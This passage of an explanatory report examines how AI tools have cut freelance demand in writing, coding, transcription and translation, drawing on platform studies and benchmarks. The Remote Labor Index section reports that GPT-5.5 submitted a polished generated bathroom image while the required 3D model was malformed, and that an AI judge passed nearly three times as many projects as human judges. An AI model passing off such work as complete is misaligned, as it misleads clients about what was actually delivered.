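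The timing of the decline is more informative. These businesses' total spending on freelance sites was shrinking by the third quarter of 2024 and kept shrinking for at least another year. Chegg's steepest losses began around the same time.

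## Did freelance coders lose work or gain it?

The evidence is more mixed for coding than for writing. In the year after ChatGPT's release, clients seem to have posted fewer ordinary programming jobs than they otherwise would have. But demand for AI-related programming rose, and web developers who already had clients may have gained work. AI has since become far better at coding, so results from 2023 are a poor guide to freelance coders' prospects now.

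### What the early studies counted

The most optimistic result comes from Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?* They used work histories from a large freelance platform to match web developers with construction designers who had similar experience, prices and ratings. Earlier research had rated construction design among the fields least exposed to ChatGPT. Everyone in the sample had taken a job before November 2022, and the study compared May to October 2022 with January to October 2023.

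Web developers' jobs rose by 6.4% and their earnings by about 66%, both relative to designers. In a similar comparison, translators had 9% fewer jobs and earned 30% less.

Studies of job posts from the same period are less encouraging for coders:

| Study | What it counted | Comparison group | Result for coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiao, Rui and Xiong | Jobs and earnings of freelancers active before ChatGPT | Construction designers | Jobs +6%, earnings +66% |
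| Demirci and colleagues | New job posts | Data entry, audio and video | −21%, with writing and engineering included |
| Liu and colleagues | New job posts | Work less exposed to language models | About −18% |
| Teutloff and colleagues | New job posts | Work that language models barely affect | Mixed: chatbot development +179%, machine learning +24% |

The 21% fall that Demirci and colleagues report covers writing, software and engineering jobs together. Writing fell by 30%, so software and engineering together must have fallen by less than 21%. If the three job types count equally, those two fell by about 16% on average, though the fall in software alone could be larger or smaller.

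Liu and colleagues grouped 1.6 million jobs by the skills clients asked for. Their estimates imply that posts fell about as much in exposed programming groups (about 18%) as in other exposed groups (about 21%). The difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

Teutloff and colleagues classed most programming as complementary work, for which demand did not clearly change overall. Within programming, the worst results were for JavaScript, HTML and CSS, the basic languages of websites. Posts for chatbot development nearly tripled as businesses tried to use the new models, and posts for machine learning rose 24% (one passage of the paper gives 29%).

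Growth in these specialities could not have made up for even a modest fall in ordinary web work, because they started from a much smaller base. JavaScript appeared in nearly a million of the posts, and deep neural network development in about a thousand. Suppose a platform has 1,000 posts for web work and 20 for chatbots. A 179% rise in chatbot posts would add about 36, while a 5% fall in web work would remove 50. Web developers in places such as Dhaka also cannot retrain as machine-learning specialists in a month.

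### Did web developers really earn 66% more?

All four results can be true as measured. Clients can post fewer jobs while established developers find more work, if beginners get less. Teutloff and colleagues found some sign of this, as posts seeking novices for complementary work fell by about 15% relative to unaffected work. Qiao, Rui and Xiong's sample excluded anyone who started after ChatGPT's release. They also couldn't count all the web development jobs on the platform, because there were too many freelancers to download data for, so their study doesn't show that total demand for web developers rose.

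The 66% estimate is probably too high even for the established developers. The paper uses the logarithm of earnings and keeps months without work in the data, so the researchers presumably added 1 to each figure first. A freelancer who goes from nothing to $1,000 then moves up by 6.9 on the log scale, while one who goes from $1,000 to $2,000 moves up by only 0.7. If 7 in every 100 web developers go from no work to a $1,000 job, the average logarithm rises by 0.48, which converts to a 62% rise in earnings. But web developers had work in only about a fifth of months, so 7 more in every 100 would raise the number with work by about a third.

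A bigger problem is the comparison group. Qiao, Rui and Xiong repeated the analysis for 11 other kinds of work, and nine of them gained relative to construction design. Photographers' jobs increased most, by about 24%, although ChatGPT could not take photographs. It seems more likely that construction designers were losing work for reasons unrelated to AI, which made most other freelancers appear to gain by comparison.

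With photographers as the comparison group instead, web developers had about 14% fewer jobs. This estimate is rough because each comparison used a different matched sample, and photography may have been growing for unrelated reasons. Still, it is close to the falls in job posts that the other studies found, which suggests that much of the conflict between the findings comes from the choice of comparison group.

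The gains were also larger for Americans. Web developers in the United States had about 16% more jobs relative to construction designers, while those elsewhere had about 6% more. The researchers think Americans had better access to ChatGPT and were more familiar with it.

### How AI could help coders first and hurt them later

Qiao, Rui and Xiong explain the difference between web developers and translators with a model in which AI first benefits every occupation and then harms it. In their account, translators had already reached the second stage.

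The model uses Cournot competition, in which sellers choose how much to sell and the total amount determines the price. A fixed number of freelancers, n, offer the same service. The price and the cost of each job are:

Price = S(a) − b × (total number of jobs)

Cost = (1 − a) × c

- a is the share of a job's tasks that AI can do, from 0 to 1.
- S(a) is the market potential, roughly the most that any client would pay. It falls as AI improves, because more clients use the AI directly.
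- b is the amount by which each extra job lowers the price.
- c is what a job costs the freelancer without AI, mostly in time.

Each freelancer picks the number of jobs that earns the most profit, given what the others are doing. The standard solution is:

Jobs per freelancer = [S(a) − (1 − a) × c] ÷ [b × (n + 1)]

Better AI changes the top of this fraction in two ways. It lowers the freelancer's costs, which makes more jobs worth doing, and it lowers what clients will pay. Freelancers gain as long as the first effect is larger. The **inflection point** is the level of AI capability at which the two effects are equal, and any further improvement leaves freelancers worse off.

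This result depends on the assumption that clients switch to AI slowly at first and then faster. The paper gives some plausible reasons for this pattern: satisfied clients recommend AI to others, businesses learn from each other how to use it, and software companies build tools for particular jobs.

In an invented example, four freelancers fix small websites. A job costs each of them $40 in time without AI, b is 1, and the market potential is S(a) = 100 − 50a².

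| Share of tasks AI can do | Market potential | Cost per job | Price per job | Jobs per freelancer | Profit per freelancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | $40 | $52.00 | 12.0 | $144 |
| 20% | $98 | $32 | $45.20 | 13.2 | $174 |
| **40%** | **$92** | **$24** | **$37.60** | **13.6** | **$185** |
| 60% | $82 | $16 | $29.20 | 13.2 | $174 |
| 80% | $68 | $8 | $20.00 | 12.0 | $144 |
| 100% | $50 | $0 | $10.00 | 10.0 | $100 |

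Up to the inflection point at 40%, freelancers do more jobs and make more profit, even though the price falls. From 40% to 60%, their costs fall by another $8 a job, but the market potential now falls by $10, so their profit shrinks. By 80% they are back where they started, and beyond that they are worse off than they would be without AI.

The price falls in every row, as the model's algebra guarantees. The model therefore can't explain the study's own headline numbers. If earnings rose by 66% while the number of jobs rose by 6%, pay per job rose by more than half, but the model predicts that it should fall.

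Qiao, Rui and Xiong tested the model using the March 2023 release of GPT-4, a more capable version of the technology behind ChatGPT. If the model is right, an occupation that lost from ChatGPT's release should not gain from GPT-4's. None of the 13 kinds of work lost and then gained, but only three had lost from ChatGPT's release, so only those three could have contradicted the model. Even if each of them had been equally likely to gain or lose from GPT-4, there would have been a one in eight chance that all three lost again.

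GPT-4 made almost no difference to web developers, whose jobs rose by only another 0.1%. In the model, an improvement in AI has little effect when an occupation is close to its inflection point. A simpler explanation is that most people in 2023 used the free version of ChatGPT, which didn't include GPT-4.

The model is still useful because it shows how a tool that helps coders in 2023 could leave them with less work in 2026. But it can't predict when that will happen, as the researchers acknowledge, and it leaves out the possibility that cheaper software leads clients to order new kinds of software.

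### More freelancers bid for coding jobs

The model also assumes a fixed number of freelancers, but ChatGPT made it easier for other people to take on programming. Someone who had never learned to code could now describe a program in English and get a working draft. They had a good reason to try, since programming jobs on the platform that Liu and colleagues studied paid an average of $345, compared with $239 for other jobs.

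In exposed fields other than programming, job posts and bids both fell by roughly 21%. In exposed programming work, posts fell by about 18% but bids by only 8%. The average number of bids per job rose by about 22% in programming and 9% in the other exposed fields.

The extra competition seems to have come from freelancers who were already on the site. Programming did not clearly attract more newly registered freelancers than other exposed work. Liu and colleagues followed 132,260 people who had bid both before and after ChatGPT's release. Those whose earlier bids had all been for exposed work shifted towards programming by about 2 percentage points more than those who had bid only for less exposed work. The shift was about 7 points among freelancers with perfect ratings.

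Programming was itself exposed work, so some of this shift may come from coders who stopped bidding for occasional writing jobs rather than from people learning a new trade. However, the freelancers do seem to have favoured easier programming. Labour supply held up best for scripting languages. This group includes JavaScript, one of the languages for which Teutloff and colleagues found the weakest demand.

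Coders who were already freelancing probably earned less, because more bidders were competing for less money. The total value of completed contracts fell by about a quarter in programming groups exposed to AI, relative to less exposed work, though this figure is rough because many groups had months with no completed contracts.

Suppose a coder in Lahore sends 100 bids a month and wins five jobs at $345 each, for $1,725. If each job now attracts 22% more bids, the coder can expect to win about four, for roughly $1,410. If a chatbot also cuts the time for each job from 20 hours to 15, the coder's pay per hour of coding rises from about $17 to $23. The coder's monthly income still falls by about $315, unless they can find other work for the hours they saved.

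The same thing can happen in the website example. At the inflection point, each of the four freelancers makes $185. If AI also allows a fifth person to enter the market, each makes only $128, less than the $144 they made before AI. Established coders can therefore lose income while AI is still making the group more productive.

Freelancers who moved into programming earned about 12% more per bid, and their total earnings did not clearly change. Those who stayed in work exposed to AI lost about 21% of their earnings, or around $1,230 a year. But the freelancers who moved may have been more capable to begin with. About 92% of the platform's freelancers came from developing economies, so these losses fell mostly on people there.

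### Can clients now do without a coder?

In 2023, Qiao, Rui and Xiong thought web developers were safe for the time being because ChatGPT could do little more than check code, look up functions and help with basic modules. A person still had to put the website together. That has changed with coding agents, which are AI programs, such as Claude Code and Codex, that can plan, write and test software and correct their own mistakes.

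*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) collects several measures of how fast these tools have improved. One comes from METR, a research group that times skilled people on software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. That length was four minutes for GPT-4 and about 17 hours for a model released in April 2026, though the second figure is slightly beyond the range METR can measure reliably. At an 80% success rate, the newer model could handle tasks of about three hours.

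A second test, Vibe Code Bench, is closer to a freelance job because the AI has to build a web application from a short written specification. In October 2026, nine recent models scored between 86% and 92% on tests of whether the application's functions worked. The benchmark doesn't measure security or whether the application keeps working once people depend on it. But many clients who post a $300 job on a freelance site also supply only a short description, and some would accept an application that mostly works.

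In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026, 32% said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because its own staff could make what they needed with coding agents. The question didn't cover freelancers, and nobody checked whether the in-house tools were any good. Still, a business that no longer needs a software company for a simple tool probably doesn't need a freelancer for it either.

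Freelance platforms are also losing customers. In the latest quarter available to Malo and colleagues, Fiverr had 21.9% fewer active buyers and 15.5% less marketplace revenue than a year earlier. Fiverr's managers partly blamed AI. Upwork had 4.1% fewer active clients and 3.6% less spending on the platform, but it reported growth in AI-related work. These totals cover every kind of freelance work, so coders may have done better or worse than the average.

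The evidence from India is weaker. Natarajan and colleagues compared job posts before and after the new AI tools came out and found a small effect that was not statistically significant. In their interviews, though, some freelancers reported less demand for simple tasks and projects, and experts and employers said the same of repetitive, clearly defined work.

The inflection point has probably passed for small websites and short scripts, because an agent can do most of the job and the client can see whether the result works. Larger projects still need someone to connect the software to a company's existing systems, protect its data and repair it when it fails. Coders who can do those things may still gain from AI, and may also find work fixing what clients have built for themselves.

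### Fewer junior hires at large companies

Researchers have better data on employees of large companies than on freelancers. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, used data on 5,414 multinational companies from January 2021 to June 2025 to study what happened when a company bought GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code and answers questions about it.

Companies that buy Copilot early may differ from others in many ways, so the researchers used the dates when companies were already due to review their GitHub contracts. Companies with earlier reviews were more likely to adopt Copilot early, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

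Among companies that adopted AI because of a review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40% within a year. Hiring of experienced software engineers did not clearly change, and the number of technical staff who left did not clearly rise. Raymond and Dillon suggest that junior engineers mostly do separate coding tasks that a manager can easily specify, hand over and check. Typical freelance coding jobs are similar, so the result is a bad sign for freelancers who do simple work.

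AI explains only part of the hiring slump. Technical hiring at these companies fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024, and Raymond and Dillon attribute 10% to 51% of that fall to Copilot, depending on their assumptions. Other possible causes include higher interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, found a smaller effect across the most exposed occupations, where hiring of people aged 22 to 25 slowed by about 14% with no clear rise in unemployment.

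More than half of the companies in the Copilot study had technical staff in India. AI could make those engineers more attractive to employers by helping them with English and unfamiliar code, or less attractive if companies mostly send abroad the well-defined tasks that AI does best. Raymond and Dillon found no sign of a shift towards India, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall or rise of up to about a third in Indian hiring after a contract review.

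These engineers work directly for companies headquartered in the Americas or Europe. The study therefore leaves out Indian outsourcing companies such as Infosys, which sell programming to other businesses. An outsourcing company could lose contracts if its clients need fewer junior coders, or win them if AI lets it charge less.

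## Which online tasks lost income first?

Transcribers and translators probably lost income first, years before ChatGPT. Illustrators may have come next, in 2022, followed by people who wrote short texts and student essays in 2023, and then by web developers. The evidence is much better for the later losses because few researchers looked for AI's effects on freelance platforms before ChatGPT's release.

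| Task | First sign of losses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | About 2017 | Anecdotal: one Kenyan transcriber's account |
| Translation | Probably before 2022 | Measured only from 2023 |
| Illustration and design | 2022 | Measured, but two studies disagree |
| Short writing | Early 2023 | Measured in several sets of platform data |
| Student essays | Early 2023 | Anecdotal: interviews with a few writers |
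| Simple web work | 2023, more clearly by 2026 | Measured, with mixed early results |
| Microtasks and data labelling | No clear date | One confirmed closure and some reported cuts, but AI may not be the main cause |

### Transcription and translation

Frida Mwangi started working as a transcriber in 2015, typing up interviews with Ellis Island immigrants and working on medical files. According to The Next Web, which retells her account from The New York Times, the work began to decline in 2017 and her pay fell. Employers told her to run recordings through AI software and fix its mistakes. She found this slower than typing from scratch because the software got medical terms wrong, but the jobs still disappeared.

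Correcting a machine's draft in this way is called post-editing, and it can cut a worker's income well before the job disappears. Suppose an hour of audio takes four hours to type up and pays $20, or $5 an hour. Software now produces the first draft, so the client halves the rate to $10. If a clear interview takes two hours to correct, the transcriber still makes $5 an hour but needs twice as many recordings to earn as much. If a medical recording takes five hours to correct, pay falls to $2 an hour.

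One person's memory isn't enough to establish when transcription work declined. In the 2018 phone survey by Melia's team, 18% of Kenyan online workers still did transcription, and they earned about as much as essay writers. In 2022 the Kenyan government was still preparing young people for online work with a transcription company. Pay could also have fallen in 2017 because so many new freelancers were joining the platforms. Most likely, clients first used software for the easy recordings, which pushed down rates for the rest, while some paid work continued for years.

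Translation probably followed a similar path. Google moved its free translation service to neural networks in late 2016, which made its translations much more fluent. Demirci and colleagues left translation out of their study because such tools had been affecting it for years. But the measured losses begin only in 2023. Qiao, Rui and Xiong found that translators were then losing jobs and earnings relative to construction designers.

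In a more recent count, the data firm Vollna analysed more than 2.2 million Upwork job posts from 2025. Translation posts fell by 20%, writing posts by 32% and IT and networking posts by 27%, according to *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅. Posts fell in 11 of the 12 main categories, so part of each decline probably reflected a platform-wide drop. Translation may have fallen less than writing because machines were already doing its easiest jobs, though the count can't confirm that.

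### Pictures, short texts and websites

Hui and colleagues found that designers and illustrators on Upwork lost about as much work after image generators came out as writers lost after ChatGPT's release. Since image generators came out first, this would mean that image work declined slightly before writing. But Latif (2026), in *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, a study of Kenyan freelancers, points out that Liu and colleagues found no comparable fall in image-based work. The two teams measured different things, since Hui's followed individual freelancers and Liu's compared whole groups of jobs.

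The type of image work may also matter. Chin and colleagues found that art and illustration fell from 1.24% of Upwork posts in the first half of 2025 to 1.10% in the first half of 2026, losing about a tenth of its share. Graphic and presentation design barely changed, from 10.61% to 10.47%. A client can get an illustration by describing it to an AI tool, whereas a presentation has to fit the company's branding, text and file formats.

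The date of the first losses is much more certain for short writing. Job posts fell by roughly a fifth to a third within ten months of ChatGPT's release, and Kenyan essay writers reported their first drop in orders in the winter of its release.

Simple web work declined later. The 2023 studies had conflicting findings on coding, but Vollna's count showed a clear decline by 2025. Freelancers could also produce websites much faster. Jasper, who runs a small firm in Nairobi, told Latif that three websites used to take a month and now took a week. At that speed, a team needs four times as many orders to stay as busy as before.

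### Microtasks and data labelling

A microtask is a very small online task, such as labelling an image, that pays by the piece. Amazon Mechanical Turk, the best-known marketplace for microtasks, opened in 2005 and paid a few cents a time for labelling data, transcribing recordings and answering surveys. The site stopped accepting new customers on 30 July 2026, and Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026) confirms that it closed permanently on 30 September.

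Mechanical Turk's closure doesn't show that AI had made its workers unnecessary. According to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026), Amazon gave no reason beyond an "assessment" of its services. Krista Pawloski, a worker and organiser, said the site had been declining for years as Amazon put less into it and workers moved to rivals. The market for labelled data had grown, but buyers increasingly wanted selected workers and expert judgement from firms such as Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, blames technology companies that build businesses on exploited workers and then abandon them.

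AI may still have contributed. In 2023 Swiss researchers estimated that up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers were using AI models to do their tasks. A client who wants a person's judgement gains little by paying someone to pass the question to a chatbot, and can't easily tell which workers do so. The number of people who lost income is also unclear. Amazon's documentation listed more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries, but the company hasn't disclosed how many were still active.

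The data company Sama cut back in Kenya, and Scale AI ended some of its operations there, according to The Next Web. Sama's Kenyan staff had moderated content for Meta. The article links these cuts to a backlash over pay and conditions and gives no number of jobs lost, so they are weak evidence that AI replaced workers.

AI-training work was unstable even when demand was strong. In Radio Generation's *Mutemi*, a critic of the industry says that companies exploit Kenyan AI-training workers briefly and then fire them, and that this repeats with the next project. AI also created some of these jobs. In 2024 Marvin, a Kenyan web developer, told Latif that Freelancer.com was hiring many Kenyans to judge AI responses, with Swahili speakers at an advantage. Workers lose income when a labelling project ends, but it may have ended because the client finished training its model or moved the work elsewhere.

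### What clients asked for in 2025 and 2026

The most recent detailed report on Upwork demand, by Chin and colleagues, compares each type of work's share of all job posts in the first half of 2025 with its share in the first half of 2026.

Web development's share fell the most, by 1.98 percentage points. This drop was larger than content writing's entire share in 2025, so web development was a much larger category to begin with. Mobile development's share grew the most.

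A share can rise while the number of posts falls. 虎嗅 reports that posts on Upwork fell by 19.1% overall in the first half of 2026. If that figure compares with a year earlier and covers the same kinds of posts, the change in each category's number of posts is roughly:

Change in posts = (share in 2026 ÷ share in 2025) × 0.809 − 1

| Type of work | Share, first half of 2025 | Share, first half of 2026 | Change in share | Implied change in posts |
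|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile development | 5.54% | 7.81% | +41% | +14% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% | −6% |
| Data entry and transcription | 1.39% | 1.09% | −22% | −37% |
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% | −44% |

These figures suggest that clients posted fewer video jobs even though video's share grew. The last column is approximate because it combines two sources. Neither source measures what freelancers earned.

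Web development fell while mobile development rose, even though AI can write code for both, possibly because clients can now make a basic website themselves, while an app must also work on different phones and pass an app store's checks. Software testing gained 0.58 points, perhaps because clients were paying people to check software that AI had helped build. The report doesn't test either explanation.

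The report also compares Upwork posts with a sample of about 37,000 ChatGPT conversations. Content writing made up 14.5% of the conversations but only 1.3% of the posts. For 43 of 63 types of work, people either used ChatGPT heavily and the work lost share on Upwork, or they used it little and the work gained share. Another 14 types lost share even though people used ChatGPT little for them.

Web development made up only 0.46% of the sampled ChatGPT conversations, yet it lost the most share on Upwork. AI could still be the cause, because the sample comes from consumer accounts and wouldn't include a client who built a website with another company's coding agent.

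Three of the report's six authors work for OpenAI and three for Upwork. OpenAI sells AI and Upwork sells access to freelancers, so both companies benefit if people believe that AI changes freelance work without ending it. OpenAI's announcement of 10 November 2026, *Work at the Frontier*, emphasises new combinations of skills and bigger budgets for AI-related projects. The report's authors had little reason to exaggerate the losses in writing and web development, which makes those losses more credible.

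### What the early losers had in common

The tasks that declined early were mostly short, separate from the client's other work and easy to explain. Most began and ended as text, and the client could often judge the result by reading it. These features matter because they make it cheap for a client to do without a freelancer. A client saves money by using AI when

Freelancer's price > (time to prompt and check × value of the client's time) + (chance of a missed mistake × damage)

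Suppose a freelancer charges $20 for a product description, and the client's time is worth $40 an hour. Writing the prompt and checking the text takes 12 minutes of the client's time, worth $8. A 5% chance of a mistake that costs $40 adds an expected $2. AI therefore costs the client $10, half the freelancer's price.

Suppose a transcriber charges $20 for an hour of medical audio. Software produces a transcript in minutes, but the client has to listen to the whole recording to check it, which costs $40. The client would spend less by paying someone else to correct the transcript, which is the job Mwangi was given. A translation can be even harder to check because the client may not read the language. This would explain why transcribers and translators often spent a period correcting machine output, while clients who wanted blog posts could stop hiring writers.

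When a task depends on context, the client has to explain more to an AI. This protects freelancers who have long worked for the client and already know that context. But a client who orders a single article from a stranger has to explain everything anyway, and can just as easily explain it to a chatbot.

Clients risk less when they use AI for small jobs. According to 虎嗅, Upwork's managers said in early 2026 that AI was clearly hurting contracts worth $500 or less. The article's examples include translating an ordinary document, designing a poster, writing product descriptions and making simple changes to a website.

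These features don't fully explain the order in which tasks lost income. Transcription and illustration declined early even though they involve audio and images as well as text. Microtasks are shorter and need less context than almost any other online work, yet demand for labelled data grew because AI companies wanted human judgements to train their models on.

### A prediction that put writing last

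Latif tried to predict which Kenyan freelancers were most at risk from AI. Writers scored as the safest of four groups and developers as the most vulnerable, almost the reverse of what the early platform data showed.

The scoring had four steps:

1. Latif listed the tasks in each occupation, using job listings and freelancers' portfolios. The lists included unpaid tasks, such as applying for work.
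2. OpenAI's GPT-4 rated each task from 1 to 10 on five features: how separable it is, how much context it needs, how much social contact it involves, how much good data is available for it, and how hard its decisions are. Latif then checked and adjusted the ratings.
3. A formula turned the ratings into scores for substitution (AI does most of the task), automation (AI does all of it, including the decisions) and enhancement (AI helps the worker).
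4. The vulnerability score rises with substitution and automation and falls with enhancement. Automation counts one and a half times as much as substitution. Unpaid tasks lower the score, because AI saves workers time on them.

The final scores run from −1 (greatest benefit) to +1 (greatest harm). Latif also surveyed 52 freelancers in Nairobi between January and July 2024 and interviewed 20 of them. The table's last column shows how worried they were about losing work to AI, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely).

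| Occupation | Score for paid tasks | Score for unpaid tasks | Unpaid share of work | Overall score | Average worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 0.32 | −0.45 | 35% | 0.05 | 2.44 |
| Virtual assistance | 0.42 | −0.66 | 20% | 0.21 | 1.76 |
| Transcription | 0.53 | −0.41 | 32% | 0.23 | 1.28 |
| Web and software development | 0.66 | −0.46 | 26% | 0.37 | 2.00 |

The overall score is an average weighted by the share of paid and unpaid work. For writing, it is (0.65 × 0.32) − (0.35 × 0.45) = 0.05.

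The adjustment for unpaid work explains why writing scored so close to zero, but the reasoning behind it is doubtful. A writer benefits from a chatbot that halves the time spent applying for jobs, but if every writer has the same chatbot, they can all send more applications for the same jobs. Saving an hour on applications also doesn't replace the income lost when a client stops ordering.

Writing would have ranked safest even without this adjustment, because it also has the lowest score for paid tasks. The main reason is that the model gives drafting articles and blog posts, the largest single task in the occupation, only 4 out of 10 for available data, compared with 8 for writing code. The rating for drafting is strange, since language models were trained on enormous amounts of published writing.

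The formula makes the rating matter a great deal. It gives each feature full weight at an ideal value and much less on either side:

Weight = e^(−(rating − ideal)² ÷ 4.5)

The ideal data rating for substitution is 8, which gets full weight, while a rating of 4 gets about 3% of full weight. The ideal for enhancement is 5, so a rating of 4 gets about 80% and a rating of 8 gets about 14%. Raising the data rating for drafting from 4 to 8 would therefore make AI look much more like a replacement for writers and much less like a helper.

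The model also seems to rank tasks in the wrong order within each occupation. It rates drafting as fairly safe (0.09) and proofreading as highly vulnerable (0.90). For transcription, it rates turning speech into text at 0.23 and reviewing the transcript at 0.90. But Mwangi's employers gave the typing to software and kept her on for a while to correct the output. Theo, a developer in the Nairobi study, said clients first used AI for website content and then found they still needed someone to edit it.

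The model measures whether AI can do a task, but a freelancer loses the order only if the client can use AI without them. This is perhaps the model's most important omission. In 2023 a shop owner could paste a chatbot's product description straight into a website, but would have struggled to turn a chatbot's code into a working online shop. Coding agents have since made that much easier. The high score for developers therefore fits the losses in web development by 2026 better than those of 2023, but the low score for writers still looks wrong.

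Latif offers other reasons why predictions and experience might differ, including slow adoption by clients and the protection established workers get from their reputations. Latif also compares the average vulnerability score of 0.21 with a fall of about a quarter in jobs on one platform. The similarity means little, because a score of 0.21 doesn't represent a 21% loss of work.

Writers were the most worried group in the survey, which fits the platform data better than the model does. But the ratings come from only 41 people in four occupations, so the gap between writers and developers could easily be chance. Latif also recruited active freelancers, partly through their contacts, so transcribers who had already lost their work, as Mwangi had, were unlikely to be in the sample. That may be why the remaining transcribers seemed the least worried.

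### How much freelance work AI can finish

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on complete freelance projects instead of rating tasks in advance. It contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth about $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Each AI gets the client's instructions and files. Human judges then compare its work with what a paid professional delivered, and count the project as automated if the AI's version is at least as good. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) introduced the test, the best AI automated 2.5% of projects.

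Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how quickly the best score has risen:

| Model | Share of projects completed |
|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The last three results date from July 2026. *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026) explains that Fable 5's initially reported score of 16.1% covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test. The later score of 15.8% corresponds to 38 of the 240 projects.

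Better models explain only part of the rise, because the July tests also gave the AIs better tools and a second AI that criticised each draft. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, three times as much as the others. If it had used the whole budget every time, each success would have cost about $950, because it failed more than five times for every project it completed. The actual cost was lower, since most projects stayed within the limit. But the average project was worth $600 and the median, according to Scale AI, was $200, so AI was not necessarily cheaper than a freelancer for these projects.

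A low score on this index is compatible with the large losses in writing, because the index mostly measures work that freelancers have been slower to lose. The Center for AI Safety's list of fields includes 3D design, architecture, video, audio, data analysis and web apps, but not articles, translation or ordinary transcription. The projects are also much larger than a typical short writing job, with a median of about 11.5 hours of human work.

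AI did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. It could finish in minutes some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours, but it failed at quicker jobs such as transcribing music. Short freelance jobs may therefore have disappeared first because clients could easily specify and check them, rather than because they were easier for AI.

Checking the work was also a problem in the test. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was malformed. An AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human judges did. A client who can't open and inspect a 3D file might also accept bad work, and so has a good reason to keep paying someone who can.

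Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, caution that even a high benchmark score wouldn't mean AI could replace whole digital professions, because the projects tested are well defined and self-contained. This is less reassuring for freelancers than for employees, since many freelancers make their living from such projects.

The July results don't include newer models such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the best current score is probably higher. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a separate test on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, in which neither model met the standard the group expects of its own employees. Clients who pay $20 for a blog post or $300 for a small website may accept a considerably lower standard.

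## Did skill and experience protect freelancers?

Skill and a good record did not protect freelancers whose work a chatbot could do. Highly rated writers on Upwork lost work too, and may have lost more than others. In fields where clients still needed an expert, such as programming, beginners seem to have fared worse than experienced freelancers. Clients may also have begun to treat freelancers as interchangeable and to choose more by price than by skill or record, which economists call commoditisation. The evidence for this shift is weaker and comes mostly from 2025 and early 2026.

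### Top-rated writers lost work too

Hui and colleagues couldn't judge the quality of Upwork writers' work directly, so they used six indirect measures of it: number of past jobs, past earnings, the skill level past clients had asked for, success rate, hourly rate, and whether the writer held Upwork's "Top Rated" badge. Writers who scored higher lost more on all six measures, and the difference in jobs lost was statistically significant on five. After ChatGPT's release, the number of jobs fell by 1.7% and earnings by 5.4% for writers without the badge, compared with 4.1% and 14.1% for those with it.

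These percentages probably exaggerate the difference. They come from the paper's log-like score, on which a freelancer with no work can't fall any further, and badge holders presumably had more work to lose. Here is an invented example in which ChatGPT takes a fifth of the work from both groups:

| | Without badge | With badge |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | 100 | 100 |
| Writers with one job a month, before | 10 | 35 |
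| Writers with one job a month, after | 8 | 28 |
| Work lost | 20% | 20% |
| Fall in average score | 0.018, or "about 2%" | 0.062, or "about 6%" |

In this invented example, badge holders appear to lose more than three times as much as the others, although both groups lost the same share of their work. The real gap was smaller, at 4.1% for badge holders and 1.7% for the others. If the real groups had started with as much work as the invented ones, badge holders would have lost about 13% of their jobs and the others about 19%, so the badge would have helped a little.

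Past earnings also had a smaller effect than Hui and colleagues report. An extra 0.5% fall in jobs went with past earnings about 2.7 times as high, not 1% higher as they write, because both quantities are on log-like scales.

In the first version, from August 2023, Hui and colleagues split writers at the median on most measures, and only two of the six differences in jobs were significant at the 5% level. They suggested that AI was narrowing the productivity gap between strong and weak freelancers, as several experiments had found. The later version adds that better writers may have been doing jobs that were easier to replace, or that weaker writers may have adopted AI sooner. Better writers also charged more and did not significantly lower their prices, so a client saved more by replacing them. The researchers couldn't test these explanations because they had no data on job posts or on who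 used AI.

The safest conclusion is that writers with strong records also lost work. It is still unclear whether they lost a larger share than weaker writers.

### Why beginners lost ground in other fields

Teutloff and colleagues found an apparently opposite result. Demand for novices generally declined in complementary work, where AI helps experts rather than replacing them.

Both findings can be true because they concern different kinds of work. Hui and colleagues studied writers, and a client who wants a blog post can often use a chatbot instead of hiring a writer, however skilled. In complementary work, AI does the easy parts, which clients had often hired beginners to do. For example, a shop owner might have paid a beginner $100 to set up product pages and an experienced developer $500 to connect the payment system. If the developer can now produce the pages with a chatbot in a few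 minutes, the shop owner only needs to hire the developer.

Maria del Rio-Chanona, one of the researchers on the skill-cluster study, said in heise online's *Artificial intelligence creates jobs for freelancers* that demand was moving away from skilled workers whose skills AI could replace and towards more specialised knowledge that it could not.

The two teams also measured different things. Teutloff and colleagues counted posts that asked for a novice, while Hui and colleagues followed people with a record on Upwork. An experienced writer may well take a job advertised for a beginner, so the two measures can differ. The Upwork sample also missed closed accounts. Beginners who couldn't find work had the least reason to keep an account open, so Hui and colleagues may understate their losses.

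Experience protected freelancers only if it was in work AI could not yet do alone, so even ten years of writing product descriptions did not protect them.

### Did clients start choosing by price?

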